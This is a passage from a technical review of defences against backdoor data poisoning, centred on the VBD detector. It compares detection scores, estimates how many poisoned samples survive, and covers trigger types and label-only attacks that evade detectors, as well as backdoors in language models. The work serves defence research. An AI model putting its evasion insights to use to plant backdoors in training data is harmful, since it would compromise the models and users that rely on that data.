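That is about 16,300 of the 90,000 clean images. Even if VBD found all 10,000 poisoned images, its F1 score would be 55%, close to the scores for the white triggers. If each detector wrongly flagged 0.02% of clean images, the F1 score would be 85%, the same as for the green square. A difference of this size is plausible because white patches are common in photographs and bright green ones are rare. On CIFAR-10, with ten detectors, an error rate of 0.1% would still allow an F1 score of about 96%.

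Separate figures for precision and recall would help to distinguish these causes. Poorly recovered patterns should reduce recall, although they can also cause false alarms, while too many detectors should mainly reduce precision. The excess of detectors is easy to fix. In these attacks, every image with the truck trigger is labeled "truck", so the truck detector needs to scan only images with that label. If every detector scanned only its own class, one detector instead of 200 would check each clean image, and VBD would not miss any more poisoned images than it does now.

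VBD's score of 0.0% at 10% opacity is clearly a failure of recall. The score is averaged over five runs for each of four triggers, so VBD must have found practically no poisoned images in any of the 20 runs. It probably recovered no usable pattern. At 20% opacity it scored 9.2%. Flagging the whole data set would have scored 18%, which is higher than VBD or ABL scored at either opacity and not far below AGPD's 20.8% and 29.0%.

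### How many poisoned images remain?

An F1 score does not tell the defender how many poisoned images VBD missed. For all-to-one attacks at 10% opacity on CIFAR-10, VBD scored about 93%. If precision and recall were equal, it found 93% of the 5,000 poisoned images, missed about 350, and wrongly flagged about 350 clean ones. But the same score is also consistent with no missed images and about 750 false alarms. At the other extreme, if every flagged image was poisoned, recall would be

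F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.93 / 1.07 ≈ 87%

and VBD would have missed about 650.

If precision and recall are equal, the 99.3% score for opaque triggers on CIFAR-10 means that 35 poisoned images go undetected. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 10,000 poisoned images, the 83.1% score for all-to-one attacks at 10% opacity means that about 1,700 go undetected. These estimates treat an average as if it were a single run. VBD would miss about 125 images with the opaque white square, where it scores 97.5%, and about 5 with the small cartoon, where it scores 99.9%.

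A few hundred poisoned images can be enough to create a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four had success rates near 100% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 250 images. Two powerful attacks could succeed with 50 or 100 images. Later tests by Pan and colleagues also suggest that a small number is enough, and led them to set a limit of 30 remaining poisoned images. By that standard, VBD's average result for opaque triggers on CIFAR-10 would be borderline, and its result at 10% opacity would fail.

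Chen and colleagues used a trigger at the same 10% opacity in their face-recognition experiments, but it was random noise spread over the whole photograph. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on images with the trigger at two higher opacities.

| Poisoned photographs | Success at 20% opacity | Success at 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 230 | 53.8% | 96.7% |
| 577 | 85.9% | 99.9% |
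| 1,154 | 95.6% | 100% |

An attacker left with 350 of these photographs could expect a success rate above 96% if she made the trigger more visible when she used it. With medium-sized opaque glasses, 57 photographs were enough for a success rate of around 90%.

The full collection had around 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people, so the average person had fewer than 500. Training used the same number of photographs per person in each pass. The poisoned photographs were a tiny part of the collection, but they made up a much larger share of the target class than 350 images would in CIFAR-10's airplane class. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are therefore the better guide for VBD.

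The number of poisoned photographs an attack needs also depends on the trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended black-framed glasses into photographs at 20% opacity, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with 57 photographs using the large glasses, and 22% of the time with 115 using the medium glasses. With 577 photographs, every pattern they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

How well the backdoor works also depends on which poisoned images remain in the training data. Tang and colleagues put a box-shaped trigger on 200 images of German traffic signs, all from one class, which made up 0.5% of the data. The backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered signs from that class and 54.6% of triggered signs from all classes. With 2,000 poisoned signs, it worked on 67.1% of triggered signs from all classes when the poisoned signs came from one class, and on 95.8% when they came from ten. The poisoned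 images that VBD misses in the airplane class would probably come from several original classes, so a network trained on them should learn a backdoor that works on most kinds of image.

The poisoned images that a detector misses may be less harmful than the same number chosen at random. A detector is most likely to miss a white square on a pale background, because the stamp barely changes the image, and the network also learns little about the trigger from such an image. The size of this effect depends on the trigger and the network, so the defender has to retrain the model and test it.

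### Retraining after removal

VBD's last step is to train a clean model, but the VBD paper does not report the accuracy or attack success rate of the resulting models. This is the largest gap in the evaluation, because the defender wants a model without a backdoor.

The defender can run part of the test without knowing the attacker's trigger. After retraining, they can stamp the recovered pattern onto images of trucks and cats and count how many the new model labels "airplane". A high count means the backdoor has survived. A low count is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, especially if the trigger is faint, because the attacker's white square may still set off a backdoor that the recovered grey patch does not.

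The VBD paper also suggests repairing a model that already has the backdoor by fine-tuning it on both the clean and the flagged images. Li and colleagues' results indicate that this may need far fewer correct detections. In its second stage, ABL minimises

loss on remaining images − loss on flagged images

The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the labels of flagged images. In the airplane example, it would unlearn the link between the white square and "airplane". Li and colleagues report that flagging 1% of the data was enough to remove the backdoor when 50% was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, that means 500 flagged images were enough even with 25,000 poisoned ones, most of which stayed in the training set.

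Deleting images therefore requires a detector with high recall, while unlearning them requires one with high precision, because unlearning clean airplanes flagged by mistake would teach the network not to recognise airplanes. A VBD defender could delete every flagged image and unlearn only the few hundred with the highest scores. It is not known whether this combination would help VBD or how it would affect accuracy.

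### False alarms on clean data

All 80 settings contain poisoned images, so they don't show what VBD does with a clean data set. The F1 score couldn't measure this, because recall is undefined when there are no poisoned images. The defender would need to know how often VBD reports a poisoned class in clean data and how many images it then removes.

These figures matter because a defender who checks every incoming data set will probably find that most are clean. VBD accepts a pattern from any one of its three networks, which makes false alarms more likely. Requiring recovered patterns to reach a minimum attack success rate should remove many of these, but the VBD paper does not give the minimum it used. Xiang and colleagues, by contrast, did test their defence on clean data.

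When no training data is poisoned, VBD can leave every sample unflagged, but ABL always flags a preset share. At a setting of 10%, ABL would remove or unlearn 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

### How fair is the comparison?

Some differences between the detectors worked against VBD. Unlike VBD, AGPD and SCAn had verified clean images to work from. The other detectors also used a ResNet18, which is far larger than any of VBD's three networks. This difference is reasonable because the network is part of each method, but the results compare whole methods, so they don't show which part of VBD is responsible for its score.

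ABL appears to have had a different advantage in the VBD paper, where the share of data it was set to flag almost certainly matched the true poisoning rate. It averaged an F1 score of 96.8% for the green square on Tiny ImageNet, which is possible only if it flagged between 9.4% and 10.7% of the data when 10% was poisoned. Li and colleagues usually flag 1%, which would have limited the F1 score to 18%. A real defender would not know the poisoning rate, and ABL would do worse with a poor guess.

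The attacks tested favoured VBD because every trigger was static. The all-to-all attacks also gave each class its own trigger position, which is easier to learn than one trigger shared by all classes.

Yuan and colleagues also published results for the same three rival methods, and comparing the two sets of results shows how much such details matter. Both teams used settings from the BackdoorBench framework. The figures are F1 scores in per cent for opaque triggers.

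| Attack | Detector | Yuan and colleagues | Aseervatham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, CIFAR-10 | AGPD | 94.7 | 91.6 |
| | ABL | 89.7 | 81.0 |
| | SCAn | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| All-to-one, Tiny ImageNet | AGPD | 99.2 | 73.9 |
| | ABL | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| | SCAn | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| All-to-all, CIFAR-10 | AGPD | 98.6 | 84.9 |
| | ABL | 2.5 | 55.8 |
| | SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two studies' results for SCAn agree well. Their results for AGPD on Tiny ImageNet differ by 25 points, probably because of the runs in which AGPD missed the target class. Such failures were less likely to appear in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, who used one opaque trigger and one target class, than in those by Aseervatham and colleagues, who averaged over six triggers and five target classes.

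ABL's all-to-all scores differ even more, and the position of the trigger may explain why. Yuan and colleagues separately tested ABL with five target classes. It scored between 1% and 11% when all classes shared a trigger and 50% when each had its own. ABL depends on the network learning the trigger quickly, which is harder when the label also depends on the image. VBD also depends on the trigger being learned quickly, and its networks are much smaller, so its 93.6% for all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10 may not hold for a shared trigger.

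Every VBD test used a poisoning rate of 10%, although Li and colleagues' results show that many attackers could succeed with 0.5%. Yuan and colleagues found that most detectors performed worse at lower rates. At 0.5%, SCAn found almost none of the poisoned images, while AGPD still found around 90% of them in most attacks.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-10, VBD's held-out fifth would contain about 50 poisoned images. That is more than the 20 suspects it needs, but its small networks would have only 200 poisoned images from which to learn the trigger. The published results don't show whether VBD would still find 93% of the 250 poisoned images. If it did, about 18 would remain, far fewer than at a rate of 10%.

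Aseervatham and colleagues presented VBD at the ECML PKDD conference in 2025 and released their code, but no one appears to have independently replicated their results. A replication should first establish which images the scores cover. The paper describes scanning the whole training set, but it also lists detection among the uses of the held-out 20%. If the scores cover only that 20%, they do not measure how well VBD detects poisoned images among the 80% used to train its small networks.

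## Does the approach work for other triggers and for text?

VBD works best when every poisoned image in a class has the same pattern in the same place, a small part of that pattern is enough to set off the backdoor, and a small network can learn the pattern. It also works only if the attacker changed the pixels. The attacks in all 80 of VBD's published tests largely fit this description. For other attacks, we can only infer how well VBD would work from its design and from tests of other detectors.

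### A trigger that changes position

Suppose the attacker places the white square in any of four positions, equally often. Only a quarter of the suspects then have white pixels at any one of them. If the original pixels have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, as in the earlier example, the variance at each position is

¾ × 60² + ¼ × ¾ × (255 − 120)² ≈ 6,117

compared with 3,600 for ordinary pixels. VBD keeps the steadiest pixels, so it would tend to discard all four squares. With these numbers, an opaque square varies less than the background only if it is in the same place in at least 17 of the 20 suspects.

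Aseervatham and colleagues propose clustering the suspects by variance and then recovering a pattern from each cluster, but they have not tested this. It could work for opaque squares, since the variance under the square is zero within a correct cluster. If the trigger can appear in four positions, each cluster would have only about five suspects. At 50% opacity, about 90 ordinary pixels would then vary as little as the trigger's pixels by chance, compared with fewer than one when all 20 suspects share a position. Taking 80 suspects would solve this in the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, but an all-to-all attack on Tiny ImageNet has too few poisoned images for that.

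Finding the clusters is the harder part. Variance across images can't be computed from a single image, so the defender needs another way to compare suspects. Raw pixels would work poorly, because having the square in the same position reduces the squared distance between two CIFAR-10 images by only about 4% in this example. Gradients should work better, since the network's response is concentrated on the trigger. VBD would also have to keep several patterns per class instead of one, and train a detector for each.

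### Triggers that depend on the image

Sample-specific attacks give each poisoned image its own pattern, which in SSBA is a watermark made by a neural network. Averaging 20 suspected images blurs 20 different watermarks together, and clustering doesn't help because every image would need its own cluster. WaNet's warping causes a similar problem because the change at each position depends on the image, so there is no fixed pattern to copy.

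In both cases, VBD would probably recover a meaningless pattern and discard it because it does not change other images' labels. The defender would then see no sign of poisoning in that class. A clean result from VBD is therefore evidence only that the class has no static trigger.

A trigger that covers the whole image is less of a problem. VBD's F1 score for the large opaque cartoon trigger was about 99.9% on both data sets. The network can rely on part of the cartoon, and VBD only has to recover that part.

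### Triggers that a small network may not learn

VBD's small network may fail to learn an all-to-all attack in which every class shares one trigger, because the label then depends on both the image and the trigger. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the model to make mistakes and gives each stamped image a random label, so the trigger does not predict any class.

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly a full-size ResNet18 learns these attacks on CIFAR-10. With a BadNets trigger and one target class, the attack success rate approached 100% within the first ten epochs. In the all-to-all and untargeted versions, it stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and in the untargeted version it was close to zero. VBD selects suspected samples by confidence, which works only if poisoned images are easier for the network than clean ones.

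Hou and colleagues also mapped the parts of an image that influenced the network most. The total influence on this map was 174 for an image with the all-to-one trigger and 508 for a clean image. For the other attacks, the total was between 513 and 559, and the influence was spread over the picture instead of concentrated on the trigger. A gradient mask would be hard to extract from such a map. VBD's good all-to-all results on CIFAR-10 do not contradict this, because each class in those tests had its own trigger position.

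VBD may have a better chance against clean-label attacks, which put the trigger only on images from the target class. In one well-known version, the Label-Consistent attack, the attacker also distorts the images so that a model learns the trigger more easily than the subject. The trigger is a static patch, which VBD might recover, but Aseervatham and colleagues did not test this attack. Because the poisoned images are correctly labelled, a person checking the suspects could not identify them by a wrong label, such as a truck labelled "airplane".

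### Searching every layer

Hou and colleagues built FLARE, a detector that does not assume the trigger is easy to learn. They noticed that the network depth at which poisoned and clean images separate depends on the attack. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, the two groups were distinct in the shallow and middle layers but mixed in the deeper ones. This helps explain why methods that use only layers near the output miss this attack.

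FLARE has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the poisoned data.
2. For each channel in each layer, find the position in the image where the value is most unusual for that channel, and record how unusual it is.
3. Combine these numbers into one list per image, compress the lists, and split the whole data set into two clusters.
4. If the larger cluster is not compact enough, drop the deepest layer and split again. Deep layers separate cats from trucks, which would break up the clean images.
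5. Flag the cluster that holds together over the wider range of densities.

The last step assumes that poisoned images share trigger features and that clean images are more varied. FLARE needs neither clean reference images nor a recovered pattern.

The table compares FLARE with Confusion Training on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images that Confusion Training found, followed by the share that FLARE found. IAD is another attack that fits the trigger to each image, and ISSBA is another name for SSBA.

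| Attack | One target class | All-to-all | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% | 4% / 100% | 0.1% / 100% |
| Blended | 100% / 100% | 15% / 99.6% | 10% / 99.4% |
| IAD | 100% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 3% / 99.4% |
| ISSBA | 100% / 100% | 12% / 99.7% | 2% / 98.6% |
| WaNet | 98% / 98% | 12% / 96% | 6% / 81% |

FLARE flagged at most 0.27% of the clean images in any of the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, it found every poisoned image in an all-to-all BadNets attack and flagged no clean ones, whereas VBD's average F1 score for opaque all-to-all triggers was 66.5%. The two tests used different triggers, so the scores are not directly comparable. The backdoor in the FLARE test also worked on only 23% of triggered images.

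FLARE missed about 970 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the untargeted WaNet attack. But a model retrained without the flagged images had an attack success rate of only 1.8%, no higher than the 2.5% for a model trained on clean data. A limit of 30 remaining poisoned images may therefore be too strict for attacks that are hard to learn.

FLARE also found all the poisoned images in the Label-Consistent attack, while Confusion Training found none. But the attack poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images, or 5,000, which is the entire airplane class it targeted. The result therefore does not show how well FLARE separates poisoned airplanes from clean ones. Accuracy after removal was 84.6%, about what a classifier would score if it had never seen airplanes and got 94% right in the other nine classes.

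The false alarm rate also depends on the compactness threshold in the fourth step. At the default of 0.02, false alarms were close to zero in the five attacks used to test the setting. At 0.05, FLARE flagged 34% of clean images in the Label-Consistent attack and 41% in the all-to-all BadNets attack. A defender without known poisoned images could not easily check the setting. On unpoisoned data sets, FLARE flagged 0.01% of CIFAR-10 but 2.9% of Tiny ImageNet, or about 2,900 images.

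### Strengthening a weak backdoor

Many detectors do badly when the network has learned the trigger only weakly. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that two older detectors had an average AUC of about 0.98 against stronger attacks, but about 0.7 when fewer images were poisoned or the trigger was fainter. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher score than a random clean one.

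The researchers measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added, and averaged the two largest changes. Across several attacks and detectors, this average had a correlation of 0.71 with the AUC. A defender cannot poison more images or make the trigger bolder, but can change how the network trains. Zhang and colleagues therefore use sharpness-aware minimisation, which solves

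minimise over *θ*: the highest loss at *θ* + *ε*, for any *ε* no larger than *ρ*

where *θ* is the network's weights and *ε* is a small change to them. In practice, each step finds a change that makes the loss worse, then updates the weights to reduce the loss there. In their tests, the neurons that responded most to the trigger responded even more strongly after this training, while many others responded less. It also increased the variation among clean images, so they rescale the network's internal values before passing them to a detector. The rescaling uses a few images known to be clean.

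Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 34.38% in the true positive rate. Their experiments covered five detectors and ten attacks, including SSBA, WaNet and the Label-Consistent attack.

VBD could train its simple poisoned model with sharpness-aware training, which might help with the faint all-to-all triggers it now misses. Their mathematical argument covers a two-layer network, which is close to VBD's in size. But sharpness-aware training usually makes networks better at the real task, and VBD needs a network that does badly at it. Only an experiment could show which effect matters more.

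### Backdoors that change only the labels

None of this helps VBD if the training images contain no trigger. In an attack called FLIP, the attacker changes a small share of the labels and leaves every image untouched, so the trigger first appears when she uses the backdoor. She chooses the label changes so that training on the ordinary images affects the network in much the same way as training on images stamped with the trigger.

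In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 changed labels, or 3% of the data. A ResNet-32 trained on these labels classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about three points. VBD would have no pattern to recover or detect.

The defender can look for wrong labels instead. Dey and Islam use DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers. They average these lists for each class and score an image by

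similarity to the closest other class − similarity to the class on its label

The label audit gives a high score to a truck labelled "deer". Because some labels are wrong, each class average includes some of the attacker's changes, so the researchers dropped the 20% of images farthest from the average and recomputed it. They compared the audit with SPECTRE, an older detector that searches the internal values of a network trained on the poisoned data.

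| Attack | Defence | Images removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| | label audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | label audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a network trained on clean labels misclassifies about 6% of dog images with the trigger as cats, so the attack accounts for most but not all of the remaining 24.3%. Two other pairs of similar classes gave almost the same result. The audit removed the backdoor completely only for trucks and deer, which look very different.

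Dey and Islam then kept the detection rule fixed and changed only the network that represents each image as numbers. A rule that compares each image's label with those of its 20 nearest neighbours had an AUC of 0.546 for the dog-to-cat attack when it used the poisoned network, little better than chance. The AUC was 0.967 with DINOv2 and 0.995 with a network that had the same architecture as the poisoned one but was trained on clean labels. The poisoned network did worse because fitting the wrong labels had moved its representations of the mislabelled dogs closer to those of the cats.

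VBD still needs a network that the attack has affected, because it looks for the effect of the trigger. Methods that look for a hidden group within a class, without checking labels, also need such a network, and they did worse with DINOv2. Activation Clustering's AUC within the cat class, for example, fell from 0.903 to 0.122.

A label audit could be a useful second check alongside VBD. A white square leaves most of a truck image unchanged, so the audit might catch the image under the label "airplane" whatever the trigger's shape or position. The check would be less reliable when poisoned images make up most of a class, because they would dominate the class average. It would also miss clean-label attacks. Dey and Islam tested only label changes on CIFAR-10, whose subjects DINOv2 already recognises well, and they warn that the method may fail on unfamiliar images such as medical scans.

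Their results also show that detection scores can be misleading when judging a defence. In the dog-to-cat attack, another method, Confident Learning, had a slightly higher AUC than the label audit (0.959 against 0.951). But after each method had removed 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the audit. AUC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender removes only the images at the top. VBD's F1 scores do not have this problem, since they are calculated from the images actually flagged.

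An attacker who knew which score the defender used could also choose labels to evade it. Against such an attacker, the label audit found 1.4% of the changed dog labels, while the simpler neighbour rule found 58.5%.

### Do static triggers need the least access?

In the FLARE experiments, attacks with other triggers worked on undefended CIFAR-10 models even though the attacker could alter the data but not the training. With one target class, ISSBA and IAD succeeded at least 99.9% of the time and WaNet 97.8%. These results contradict the claim by Aseervatham and colleagues that static triggers need the least access, which is their reason for calling them the most realistic. FLIP needs even less access than a static trigger such as a white square, because someone who only supplies labels, such as a crowd worker, could carry it out.

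The argument is stronger if it is about the attacker's effort. Painting a white square on some images is easy, whereas ISSBA requires a network to create the watermarks and FLIP requires the attacker to train several models first. Aseervatham and colleagues have in mind attackers who run other people's scripts without much knowledge. But Hou and colleagues took their attacks from a public research toolkit, so ready-made code exists for many advanced triggers too. An attacker also needs no extra access and little extra skill to move a square between a few positions. Static triggers are a sensible first target for a defence, but the VBD paper gives no figures on which triggers real attackers use.

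### What changes for text

An attacker can make an image trigger faint, for example by blending a white square into a photograph at 10% opacity, but can't partly insert a word into a sentence. A text trigger is usually a rare word, a fixed sentence, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. Even the simplest text triggers often have no fixed position, because attackers insert the word or sentence at a random point.

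Gradients also work differently for text. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The defender can take the gradient with respect to these numbers, and its size shows how much the word affects the decision. But only some embeddings correspond to real words, so changing an embedding in the direction of the gradient usually produces one that no word has.

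Some parts of VBD's approach should be easier with text. If the defender recovers the right word and inserts it into clean sentences, the synthetic positives contain the attacker's exact trigger, without the dilution that affects blended images. The defender could find candidate words by looking for those that the suspects share, instead of looking for pixels that vary little. Triggers based on style or grammar are harder to handle, because the defender would have to rewrite whole sentences to make synthetic positives.

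Tests of Z-SEQ, an existing text defence, fit this expectation. Z-SEQ looks for words that occur suspiciously often with one label. In *BadWindtunnel*, Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, which does not look for particular words. The table shows average attack success rates, calculated from their results on three data sets of film reviews and offensive messages.

| Trigger | No defence | Z-SEQ | BadWindtunnel |
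|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 94% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Fixed sentence | 99% | 11% | 3% |
| Biblical style | 90% | 79% | 22% |
| Grammatical pattern | 78% | 49% | 6% |

These averages leave out a fourth data set, AG News. There, the undefended model and all five rival defences have identical figures for the sentence and style triggers, which suggests a copying mistake.

BadWindtunnel trains a trial model that it later discards. It first balances the classes and scrambles the letters in some of the words, which makes the meaning harder to learn but affects the trigger less. It then measures how much the model's confidence in each text rises over one epoch, and takes the most common label among the 5% of texts with the largest rise as the target. Within that label, a mixture of two normal distributions gives each text a probability *p* of being poisoned. If the two groups overlap too much, the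 method adds more noise and repeats the trial.

The real model then trains on all the texts, with the loss for each text in the target class multiplied by

artanh(0.8 − 1.6*p*)

This weight is about 1.1 when *p* is 0, zero when *p* is 0.5, and about −1.1 when *p* is 1, so the model learns from probably clean texts, ignores doubtful ones, and unlearns probably poisoned ones. With these weights, a defender doesn't have to choose the cut-off that VBD's yes-or-no labels require.

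*DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, detects triggers when someone uses a finished language model, so it does not search the training set. It measures how far a text's internal values lie from those of clean texts, and how much of the change between layers runs in a single direction. The score is a weighted sum of the two. The detector needs some clean texts. Over four models and three data sets, it missed an average of 6.3% of triggered texts and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The miss rate varied widely. On one set of film reviews, with BERT, an older language model, it missed none of the texts with a rare-word trigger but 44% of those with a grammatical trigger.

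Neither BadWindtunnel nor the method by Hu and colleagues combines synthetic positives with self-training. BadWindtunnel repeats its trial with more noise but does not train a detector on its own labels. Hu and colleagues use the flagged texts to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

### Planting a rule and learning to detect it

An attacker's trigger can be any rule that separates triggered from ordinary inputs, such as "contains these three words". Training a detector would be hopeless if the attacker could plant a rule that no defender could learn in a reasonable time, even from labelled examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot plant such a rule when it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data.

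The proof treats the attacked model as a detector. The model has learned to behave differently on triggered inputs, so checking whether the backdoor fires also tells the defender whether the trigger is present. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the same training and get an equally good detector. Its error rate is at most

*ε*₁ × share of inputs with the trigger + *ε*₀ × share without it

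where *ε*₁ is how often the backdoor fails on triggered inputs and *ε*₀ is how often it fires on others. If these are 10% and 5% and half of the inputs carry the trigger, the detector is wrong at most 7.5% of the time.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule checked whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 triggered examples.

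| Rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Guessing would give 50%. With the hard rule, the attacked models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Published attacks based on grammar, style and word statistics gave similar results, and the attacker and defender were never more than two percentage points apart on average.

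A second experiment used triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to be present, and measured how many examples each side needed to bring the error down to 5%. The two numbers were the same or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. One step is a factor of about three, so the match is approximate.

All of this assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which a VBD defender lacks. Kaneko accepts this and describes getting representative examples as the only remaining barrier. VBD tries to overcome this barrier with the recovered pattern, the stamped images and the pseudo-labels. With FLIP, the training set contains no triggered examples to label.

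Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with only the backdoored model. An existing method, Piccolo, produces strings that might be part of the trigger, and the defender uses them to create test inputs. The defender runs each input through the backdoored model and labels it by whether the backdoor fires. For triggers of one or two strings, this method worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many examples, and for ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000.

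This is the closest text experiment to VBD's use of synthetic examples, although it involves no self-training. It also suggests a simple change to VBD, which is to keep only the copies where the stamp changes the simple poisoned model's decision. This would remove many of the contradictory examples that faint stamps create, but it could not correct a wrong pattern that the model also responds to.
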